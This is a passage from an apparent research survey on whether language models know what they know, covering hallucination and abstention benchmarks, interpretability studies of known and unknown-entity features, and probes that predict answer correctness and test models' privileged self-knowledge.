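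Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. If C, I, P and D are the numbers of responses with these four grades, and N is their total, then

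- accuracy = C / N
- net score = 100 × (C − I) / N
- hallucination rate = I / (I + P + D).

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator. A rate of 50% means that, of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it answered half wrongly and declined or only partly answered the rest. It doesn't mean that half of all the model's answers are false.

An answer with probability p of being right changes the net score by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so declining is better when p is below one half. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that only three models scored above zero, the best at 4.8. A model that declined all 6,000 questions would have scored 0, higher than nearly every model they tested.

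### Results for current models

Scores have risen a lot since then. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 later in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33 in Artificial Analysis' ranking, and GPT-6 Astra scored 44 in a later one. Both rankings still used the original questions.

In late 2026, the leader on the new questions is Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The table combines the published figures with values calculated from them, which are marked "implied":

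| Model and reasoning setting | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | 67 | about 57% (implied) |
| Claude Fable 5.2, extra high | 78% | 65 | about 59% (implied) |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 77% | 64 | about 57% (implied) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | at most about 66% (implied) | at most 64 (implied) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | at most about 66% (implied) | at most 64 (implied) | 4% |

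At its highest setting, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, was 67, so it answered 12% incorrectly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered incorrectly, was 12/21, or about 57%, though rounding in the published figures could shift this by several points. About 13% of its full answers (12/91) were wrong.

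The ranking's top three net scores put an upper limit on the Gemini models' accuracy. If a is accuracy and r is the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the net score is 100 × [a − r(1 − a)]. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4% and a net score no higher than 64, so its accuracy can't be above about 66%. It must therefore have declined or only partly answered at least about a third of the questions. It gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions, compared with 12% for Claude Fable 5.2.

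Claude Fable 5.2 answers many more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, so it is more useful to someone who can check the answers. Someone who can't may prefer Gemini 4 Carbon because it gives far fewer wrong ones.

Artificial Analysis has published some of the questions, so developers could train models on them. But across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.991), and the average difference was only 0.2 points. There is little sign, then, that training on the public questions has inflated the scores.

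### What a single figure can hide

Three invented models show how accuracy and the hallucination rate can each mislead. Each model gets the same 100 questions and gives no partial answers.

| Invented model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly declines | 5 | 4 | 91 | 1 | 4% | 56% |
| Declines when unsure | 79 | 3 | 18 | 76 | 14% | 96% |
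| Never declines | 79 | 21 | 0 | 58 | 100% | 79% |

The model that mostly declines has the lowest hallucination rate, 4/95, because it rarely answers, not because it is good at recognising what it knows. Almost half of the answers it gives are wrong. The other two models have the same accuracy, but one declines 18 of the 21 questions it can't answer and the other declines none, a difference that accuracy alone doesn't show.

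Very small models have come near the top of the ranking for low hallucination rates. LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, is third on version 1.1 with a rate of 8%. An earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis put MiniCPM5-1B first with 1%. Models of that size hold far fewer facts than the leading models, so they presumably decline most questions.

Hallucination rates are also hard to compare because each model's rate covers a different set of questions. Claude Fable 5.2's rate covers the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, which are probably among the hardest. A small model's rate also covers many easier questions, including some on topics that may have barely appeared in its training data, where declining to answer could be easier.

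AA-Omniscience doesn't reveal omissions either. Nobody makes a model answer the questions it declines, so researchers can't tell how many it could have answered correctly. The net score reflects the lost points, but it treats a model that declines a question it knows the same as one that never learned the answer. To separate the two, researchers would also have to ask for an answer to every question, as Park and colleagues did.

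### Questions with no answer

A knowledge check should also return "no" if a question has no answer at all. AbstentionBench tests whether models decline questions that are unanswerable or lack necessary information, using 20 datasets, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench* page. Results from May 2026 are available for two of these datasets, in Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP* for maths problems without a solution and in Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench BB Known Unk* for questions whose answers nobody knows. The table gives the share of such questions that each model declined:

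| Model | Unanswerable maths problems | Questions whose answers nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67.9% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 62.3% | 82.6% |

The models tried to answer about a third of the unanswerable maths problems instead of declining them, even though their accuracy on this dataset was between 96 and 100%. None of them declined a problem that did have an answer.

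These samples are probably small. The percentages are consistent with 53 maths problems and 23 questions of the other kind, which would mean that the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 in the last column comes from four questions. The difference between the two columns is much larger, possibly because an unanswerable maths problem looks like thousands of solvable ones, while a question about something unknowable is often recognisable from its wording.

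A model that declines to answer may not correctly identify why it is uncertain. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty caused by the question, such as missing information, from uncertainty caused by gaps in the model's knowledge. The paper tested 18 leading models on more than 3,500 questions from six datasets and found that even the best had trouble telling the two apart. Models with high accuracy weren't always good at this. The distinction matters because a system should ask the user to clarify an incomplete question but search for a fact that the model lacks.

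Users can also ask about something real in a way that assumes the model knows it. In *Doctor Fry's test*, an informal experiment posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked GPT-5.6 Sol what it thought of a description of Fry's cricketing abilities in Derek Winterbottom's *Doctor Fry*, a little-known book. The model called the author's assessment "slightly generous" without first warning that it might not know the text. Its replies were similar at every reasoning setting. This is only one question about one book, but its wording is typical of how people talk to chatbots and doesn't prompt the model to check whether it knows the passage.

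### Confident errors and later events

Errors are hardest to catch when the model is confident in them or repeats them. Simhi and colleagues found that the models they tested were sometimes confident in wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. OLMo 2 often repeated its wrong answers about events that happened after its training.

OLMo 2 is a small open model by current standards, and leading models might recognise from a date in a question that it is about something after their training. A developer can avoid relying on this by having a program send every question about recent events to a search engine, without first checking what the model knows.

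AA-Omniscience doesn't measure how often leading models repeat their errors, because Artificial Analysis asks each question only once. The company also describes the wider set of tests that includes AA-Omniscience as primarily English. A model that recognises gaps in its knowledge when questioned in English may do so less reliably in a language with less training text, so a developer serving users in other languages should test it in those languages.

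### Whether stronger and reasoning models do better

Stronger models answer more questions correctly, so a check has fewer errors to catch. It is less clear whether they are also better at recognising the errors they still make.

In AwarenessBench, size made little difference within two families of models. Qwen3 235B has about 29 times as many parameters as Qwen3 8B, but its verdicts matched the outcome 28% of the time, compared with 26% for the smaller model. GPT-OSS 120B scored 38% and GPT-OSS 20B scored 35%.

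The differences between reasoning models and related models without reasoning were larger. DeepSeek R1 scored 20 points more than DeepSeek V3, and GPT-5 Thinking scored 23 points more than GPT-5 Chat. But reasoning also helps models answer the questions correctly, and by the formula above, extra right answers could produce gains of this size even if the models had become no better at spotting their errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 10 points less with thinking turned on.

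Raising Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning setting from "high" to "max" also made little difference to its results on AA-Omniscience. Its accuracy rose from 77% to 79%, and its share of wrong answers fell from about 13% to 12%. On 3,000 questions, changes this small could be due to chance. The model was already reasoning at the "high" setting, so the comparison doesn't show how it would perform without reasoning.

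Often, one model has known the most and another has been best at declining when unsure. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Anthropic's models led its overall ranking because of their low hallucination rates, while xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. In a 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

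A model can also give fewer wrong answers without knowing more. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20 points more than Gemini 3 Pro had at its release, although Artificial Analysis lists their accuracy as 55% and 56%. Nearly all of that gain must therefore come from giving fewer wrong answers. We can't tell from these totals whether the newer model was better at recognizing which answers were wrong or just more willing to decline.

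## What inside a model produces the judgement that it knows?

If a model declines a question about an invented athlete but answers one about a famous athlete, something in the network must differ between the two cases before the model writes the first word of its reply. Researchers have found part of that difference, which in several models seems to depend largely on whether the name is familiar. A familiar name doesn't guarantee that the model knows the fact in question.

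A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because the network uses each one for many unrelated purposes. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many activations that correspond to something a person can name, such as basketball or an apology. Each feature has a direction in the space of activations, like the direction a linear probe uses, and the feature's strength varies from text to text.

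A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that finds features without anyone listing them in advance. It approximates the activations x of one layer by a sum,

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b,

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j, aⱼ is its strength and b is a constant. Its training penalises errors in this sum and also penalises every strength above zero, so the autoencoder has to describe each text with a few features out of many thousands. Researchers then name a feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

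### Features for familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that separate the names a model knows from those it doesn't. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had Google's Gemma 2 models fill in facts about each one. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers discarded the rest.

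They scored each feature by how often it was active at the last token of a name:

s = (share of known names with the feature active) − (share of unknown names with it active).

A feature that was active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. The researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four kinds of name, to rule out those that responded only to one kind, such as films. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the scores rose until about the ninth layer and then levelled off.

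The best feature for unknown names was active on the invented names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" (a film) and "Turquoise Submarine" (a Beatles song). Its counterpart for known names was active on the real versions. The unknown-name features were also active more often on 283 songs released after the models were trained.

To test whether these features affect what a model does, the researchers used steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations (x + αd). They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it normally declined. Adding the unknown-name direction made it decline almost all of them, and in another example made it decline to answer about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player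 who doesn't exist.

The amounts added were about twice the size of the activations themselves, so the model was in a state it would never reach in ordinary use. The researchers got more convincing evidence by altering the weights so that no part of the network could produce the unknown-name direction. The model then declined far fewer questions. They had found the direction with autoencoders trained on the version of Gemma that had only learned to predict text, which suggests that chat training linked refusals to a distinction the network could already make.

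The features also affect recall. When the model answers a question about a film, parts of the network called attention heads carry information from the film's name to the place where the answer begins. These heads attend less to unknown names, and adding the unknown-name direction made them attend less to known names too.

In an experiment that comes close to a knowledge check, researchers asked Gemma, "Are you sure you know the player …? Answer yes or no", with a name filled in. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction for known names made "yes" less likely, and adding the known-name direction for unknown names made it slightly more likely. These directions therefore influence the model's answers about what it knows, but in this case they were too weak to overcome its tendency to say yes.

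Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict which of the questions it attempts a model will get wrong. The best one in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.73. That feature is active on news reports about a fire whose cause is still under investigation, so it may represent anything unknown rather than specifically the model's own ignorance.

### A model that declines by default

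Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features and traced which features strengthened or weakened others. They then tested their findings by changing the same features in the original model.

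One of their questions was "Which sport does Michael Batkin play?" Without the chat format, the model simply continued a sentence about Batkin with "Pickleball". In a conversation, it apologised and said that it couldn't find a definite record of him. For a question like this, the path through the network is roughly as follows:

1. The format of a conversation between a human and an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
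2. The name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. If the name is familiar, as with Michael Jordan, it also activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both of the other groups.
4. If the "can't answer" features stay active, the model apologises. Otherwise, features for the topic determine the answer.

The model therefore declines by default, which Anthropic calls counter-intuitive in its summary of the research. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies like "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

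The same mechanism can produce hallucinations. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it replied that it couldn't name one with confidence. Several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question as well.

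An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the "can't answer" signal starts at 5, and the model declines if more than 2 remains. Batkin's name removes nothing, which leaves 5, so the model declines. Jordan's name removes 5, which leaves 0, and Karpathy's removes 3.5, which leaves 1.5, so the model answers about both. In this simplified version, the amount removed depends only on the name, so the model would be as willing to name Karpathy's first published paper as to say what he works on.

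Lindsey and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects a deeper awareness of the model's own knowledge or only a plausible guess based on which names are familiar. The Karpathy error supports the second explanation, at least for that question. If a knowledge check relies on the same mechanism, it will probably be too permissive with obscure questions about famous people, and users have little reason to doubt the answers to those questions.

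The account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, although the diagram suggests that it should have. Other interventions worked only when they were much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are the successful ones.

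### A model that answers by default

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Tests of this kind often compare easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training, so a classifier that seems to detect ignorance may only be detecting a recent year in the question. Kazei therefore added questions about obscure older facts, which were probably in the model's training data but which it was likely to get wrong.

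| Type of question | Number | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the training cutoff | 143 | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 95 | 147 | 246 |

The model declined 147 of the 784 questions, all from the last group, in which nearly every question names a year. Its refusals almost always began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". It declined none of the obscure questions and got two thirds of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong winner of the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, which went to Rod Steiger. This model seems to decline because a question looks recent, not because it detects that it can't recall the answer.

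Kazei searched the 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder for ones that distinguish refusals from wrong answers. One feature was active in every refusal and made the model start its reply with "As". Kazei found no similar feature for wrong answers, and concludes that an invented answer is the model's ordinary attempt to answer when the fact is missing. But the autoencoder captures only about half of the variation in the activations, so a marker of wrong answers could exist in the other half.

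Steering showed that the refusal direction has little to do with knowledge. Kazei added it to the model's activations on questions the model had answered wrongly, at a strength slightly below the size of the activations. 97% of the replies then opened with refusal words, but only 30% ended as refusals, and the others went on to give an answer. Writing the opening words for the model gave about the same result. When Kazei subtracted the direction on questions the model had declined, up to 77% of the replies became wrong answers, so the refusals had not been replacing correct answers.

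Kazei also trained linear probes to predict whether an answer would be right, and compared them with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, topic and type. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was more accurate than the best of these classifiers by 2.4 percentage points on all questions and by 3.0 points on those from before the cutoff, but it was 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure questions. The last two differences could be due to chance. The gain on all questions held up when Kazei repeated the comparison on balanced samples, but it is small. A probe can therefore be accurate while revealing little about the model beyond what can be predicted from the question alone.

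On Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, the probe beat the question-only classifiers by 25 points on a sample from PopQA and 21 points on one from TriviaQA, two standard sets of factual questions. The margins for Qwen3-1.7B were 4 and 10 points. Most of the probe's advantage on Llama remained after Kazei removed the questions Llama had declined. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the probe's advantage on the larger Qwen3-4B was only 6 points on PopQA. Llama also declined 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it didn't answer correctly, while Qwen3-1.7B declined about a third. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage in Llama's later training that taught it to decline questions it had been confidently answering wrong.

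Whether a model declines by default may depend on how its developers trained it. Kazei groups Gemma with Claude as a model that declines by default, but the Gemma models seem to fall between declining and answering by default, since they declined only some of Ferrando and colleagues' questions about unknown names.

A single author ran the study on a laptop and used an AI coding tool to write the analysis code and the first draft. All the models have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the Qwen models ran with thinking switched off. Qwen3-1.7B graded all the answers, including its own, although a second grader with web search mostly agreed with it. An automated audit of the 400 unverified questions flagged 22 as having a wrong reference answer or a false premise and 43 as ambiguous. These flaws affect the correctness results more than the refusal results, because a bad reference answer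 can cause a right answer to be marked wrong but can't turn it into a refusal.

### Predicting success from the question

Larger models give more support to the idea that activations hold information about coming errors. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their linear probe on trivia questions and then tested it on other subjects without retraining it. They compared it with the model's own stated confidence and with a text-only predictor. The predictor learned from each model's right and wrong answers, but it saw only a numerical summary of the question's text, computed by a separate OpenAI model. The table gives AUROCs averaged over six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters:

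| Questions | Linear probe | Text-only predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the text-only predictor did slightly better than the probe, so a question's text alone reveals a lot about whether a model will get it right. The probe did much better on most of the other subjects. Part of its advantage may be that the text-only predictor adapts poorly to new kinds of questions, and one trained on questions about cities might have come closer. (Whether another model's activations would predict success equally well is a separate question.)

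None of the methods worked on word problems. Whether a model can solve one depends on steps it hasn't yet taken when it finishes reading the question. A probe applied at that point is better suited to questions the model answers by recall.

The probe gave robust results with 160 graded answers, and it did as well with 2,560 as with all 48,540. It worked best in the middle or later layers. Some of the models occasionally replied "I don't know" although the prompt pressed them for an answer, and those questions had lower scores than most of the questions the models answered incorrectly.

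When Mistral 7B gave the birth years of notable people, the right answers that the probe scored highest included those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was for A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*. The model said he was born in 1892 instead of 1882. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret the probe's direction as confidence, but these cases would look the same if the probe were measuring how familiar each name is.

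Stated confidence did badly on most subjects, although for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, it beat the probe on simple arithmetic (0.91 to 0.84). *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) also found that activations often predict whether an answer is right better than the model's stated confidence does. Its classifiers used activations from the first token of the answer, so the model had already begun to reply, and were about 75% accurate across six models. For Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, the best classifier was 77.6% accurate, compared with 63.4% for confidence stated after answering. Confidence stated before answering was no better than always guessing the more common outcome, which would be right 62.1% of the time. For the newer Llama 3 8B, though, confidence stated after answering was 78.9% accurate, slightly better than the best classifier.

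### Checking a claim without looking it up

A probe can also judge a finished statement, including one written by a person or another model. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, compared 18 ways of doing this on nine sets of claims. People wrote the claims in some sets and models generated them in others, and one set covered 25 languages.

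Their method, INTRA, has a model read a claim such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris". For each layer in the middle third of the network, it takes a weighted average of the activations of all the claim's tokens, and a linear classifier converts that average into a probability. It then puts the layers' probabilities on a common scale and combines them into one score. The researchers trained it only on claims made from PopQA questions, so the other eight sets test whether it works on new material. The table compares its AUROC with that of three alternatives, including a simple probe based on the difference between average activations for true and false claims.

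| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTRA | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.695 | 0.733 |
| Difference of averages | 0.714 | 0.587 | 0.733 | 0.678 |
| Asking the model in words | 0.747 | 0.722 | 0.691 | 0.720 |
| Asking in words, with web search results | 0.777 | 0.782 | 0.765 | 0.775 |

INTRA had the best average of the methods without search, but it was barely better than asking in words. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a much larger model, reached 0.84 when researchers asked it in words without search. A developer who can use a stronger model may therefore gain more from that than from reading a small model's activations. But INTRA needs only one pass over the claim and about a twentieth of the computing time of asking with search results. In languages other than English, models also refused up to 58% of the time when asked in words.

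Asking the model in words worked much better here than in the tests of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, probably in part because the model had a complete claim to judge. Recognising a right answer is often easier than producing one. Vazhentsev and colleagues also gave the model ten worked examples and had it reason step by step. Stated confidence may do badly in some studies partly because the prompt gives the model little help.

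### Recall or truth?

All these methods assume that a model's activations differ between right and wrong answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, and that what it recalls can be false. A model that has never learned anything about Brenda Johnston might say that she was born in Portland, just because Portland is a city. But it might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has often seen the two names together. Both answers are wrong (Obama was born in Honolulu), but only the second comes from something the model has learned about the person.

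To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 statements, then blocked the network from passing information from the subject's name to later tokens. They classed an error as associated with the subject if the block changed the model's next-token probabilities more than it did on average for right answers, and as unassociated otherwise. There were 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

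They then tested how well different signals distinguish each kind of error from right answers. The table gives the AUROCs:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

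Page views contain no information about the network, but they detected unassociated errors almost as well as the best probe. Much of a probe's apparent ability to predict errors could therefore come from detecting how well known the subject is. For associated errors, page views and answer probability were no better than guessing, and the probes were only somewhat better. After training to decline questions that lead to each kind of error, the model declined 82% of new questions that lead to unassociated errors but only 33% of those that lead to associated ones.

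Associated errors made up 16% of all errors but were more common for popular subjects. In the most popular group, 52% of answers were right, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Suppose, using invented rates, that a probe accepts 90% of the right answers, 80% of the associated errors and 20% of the unassociated ones. Out of 1,000 answers about subjects in this group, it would accept 468 right answers, 112 associated errors and 68 unassociated ones. Wrong answers would fall from 48% of all answers to 28% of the accepted ones, but most of the remaining errors would be associated ones, which the probe has trouble detecting.

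Part of this result follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They called an error associated only if it depended on the subject's name more than the average right answer did, so associated errors had to resemble right answers in that respect. They acknowledge this and point to evidence that doesn't come from the sorting. For example, the activations at the subject's name were about as large for associated errors as for right answers, but up to 5% smaller for unassociated errors.

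The argument fits Lindsey and colleagues' Karpathy example, because the famous paper Claude named is about the kind of AI Karpathy works on. It also fits the high score for Milne's wrong birth year. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues didn't separate the two kinds of error, so their AUROC of 0.75 for birth years could come mostly from distinguishing famous people from obscure ones. Kazei's comparison doesn't rule this out for Llama either, since a classifier that sees only the words of a question has no direct information about which names are famous.

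Simple arithmetic is harder to explain in this way. The probe had an AUROC of 0.83 there after training only on trivia, although a sum contains no famous or obscure names. (Small numbers are more common in training text than large ones, so familiarity of another kind could still play a part.)

The fact-checking results also suggest that activations contain more than familiarity. Vazhentsev and colleagues divided the PopQA claims into five groups by the popularity of their subjects, and INTRA beat the other methods in every group. Subjects within a group are about equally famous, so fame alone would be of little help in judging those claims. But INTRA's training data also came from PopQA, and the researchers didn't separately test false claims that match a strong association, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago. INTRA might still accept such claims.

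The strongest evidence against a pure recall account may be the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues measured. Their probe compared several answers to the same question, so the subject was equally familiar each time, and it still ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than the model's output probabilities did. So the activations must contain some information about which answer is right, although a probe given only the question may not be able to use it.

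Cheang and colleagues tested only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on short factual statements. They didn't ask either model in words whether it knew the answer, so it is unclear whether a model's own answer to that question would fail on associated errors in the same way as a probe. A developer could find out by testing a knowledge check on facts about well-known people that the model often gets wrong.

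## Does a model know more about its own knowledge than another model does?

On trivia, predictions of whether a model would answer correctly were slightly more accurate when based on the question's text than when made by a linear probe on the model's activations. A knowledge check may therefore work even if the model has no special information about itself, and another model might do the check just as well.

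A model has privileged access when it has information about its own state that an outside observer of the same question lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example. You can feel that you are hungry, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you say. To test a language model for privileged access, researchers have the model and an equally able outsider predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. Both get the same question and the same training examples. If the model uses information from its own state that the question doesn't reveal, it should predict better than the outsider.

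A model can accurately predict which questions it will get right without knowing more about its own knowledge than another model does, because hard questions look hard to everyone. Suppose a model answers 50 questions about capital cities and 50 about the middle names of obscure politicians, and gets 48 of the first group right and 2 of the second. Someone who has never used the model could predict "right" for every capital and "wrong" for every middle name, and 96 of those 100 predictions would be correct.

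### Predicting another model's answers

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained two open models of similar size, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, to predict whether their own and each other's answers on the multiple-choice test MMLU were correct. The predictor was given only the question in one version, as with P(IK), and both the question and the answer in the other, as with P(True).

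| Predictor | Whose answers | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, answer shown | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama's | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Qwen | Llama's | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen | Qwen's | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen's | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

When the answer was visible, Qwen was much better than Llama at judging whether Llama's answers were correct. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge (it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly, against 78.3% for Llama), since a model that can answer a question correctly can recognise a wrong answer to it. Hiding the answer removed most of that benefit, and the two models then predicted Llama's results about equally well.

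Llama gets about 78% of the questions right, so always predicting "right" would match either model's question-only accuracy on Llama's answers. The AUROCs are more informative, and they are consistent with a small advantage in self-prediction that the researchers don't discuss. Qwen's AUROC was 0.031 higher than Llama's on Qwen's answers but only 0.006 higher on Llama's. If Qwen were simply the better predictor, its lead should be about the same in both cases. The difference is what one would expect if each model were slightly better at predicting its own results, but it is small enough that it could easily be chance.

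When the answers were shown, the pattern reversed, and Qwen's lead was larger on Llama's answers (0.087) than on its own (0.054). Another model with different gaps in its knowledge is less likely to share the error behind a wrong answer. In a further test without any training, Qwen3 8B was the best of five small models at judging every model's answers, but it judged its own answers less well than any other model's.

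Xiao and colleagues then trained one copy of Qwen3 8B on the combined graded records of eight models. It predicted Qwen3 8B's results with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3 8B's own record. It also predicted Phi-3-mini's results better than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini itself (0.876 versus 0.853), although its training data included no records from Phi-3-mini. The combined predictor had eight times as many training examples, which may explain much of its advantage, but a developer can collect such records easily. On a different set of questions, TriviaQA, it still ranked answers well but had a calibration error of 0.105. Rescaling its confidences with 5% of the new examples reduced the error to 0.031.

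### Questions on which models disagree

Models of similar size, trained on similar text, tend to know the same things. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that this overlap can hide privileged access. In their tests, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Activations that show whether one model knows an answer will therefore usually predict whether the other will answer correctly too.

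Suppose two models, a target and an outsider, agree in this way on 800 of 1,000 questions. One probe reads the outsider's activations and detects perfectly whether the outsider will be right. When it is used to predict whether the target will be right, it is correct on all 800 agreements and wrong on all 200 disagreements, so it scores 80%. A second probe reads the target's own activations and is correct 80% of the time on both the agreements and the disagreements. Both probes score 80% overall, but on the disagreements the first scores zero and the second still scores 80%.

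Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained probes on all the questions and tested them only on the disagreements. If they had also trained only on the disagreements, a probe could have learned to detect whether the outsider would succeed and predict the opposite for the model itself. Each probe read the activations at the last token of the question. The three main models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Three of the five datasets were factual (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two were mathematical (MATH and GSM1K).

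The table shows how much higher the AUROC was, averaged over layers, with a model's own activations than with the best outsider's. These figures come from a stricter version of the test that added the larger Qwen3 32B as a possible outsider.

| Model | Mintaka, all | TriviaQA, all | HotpotQA, all | Mintaka, disagreements | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
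| Gemma 2 9B | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.021 | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 |

Only Gemma had an advantage on the full sets. Its activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so they may simply represent questions better. On the disagreements, all three models had an advantage on every factual set, although two of the nine advantages were not statistically significant in this stricter version.

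On MATH, the differences on disagreements were slightly negative, between −0.004 and −0.011. Whether a model can solve a problem seems to depend mostly on the problem, which any model can read, whereas two models of the same size may have learned different obscure facts. GSM1K also showed no advantage, but each pair of models had only 142 to 216 disagreements on it.

### How large the advantage is

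The paper sums up the factual advantage as about 5%. This isn't five points of accuracy or of AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own activations close:

(AUROC with own activations − AUROC with the best outsider's) / (1 − AUROC with the best outsider's).

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gain of 0.034 closes 6.8% of the distance to a perfect AUROC of 1. The outsider's AUROC was therefore about 1 − 0.034/0.068 = 0.50, and Gemma's own was about 0.53. Across all nine cases, the same calculation gives roughly 0.50 to 0.57 for a model's own activations, where 0.5 is guessing. At the best layers, the gains were larger (0.030 to 0.081), but a model's own activations reached only about 0.53 to 0.59. A probe with this much privileged access would help little in deciding which disputed questions to answer.

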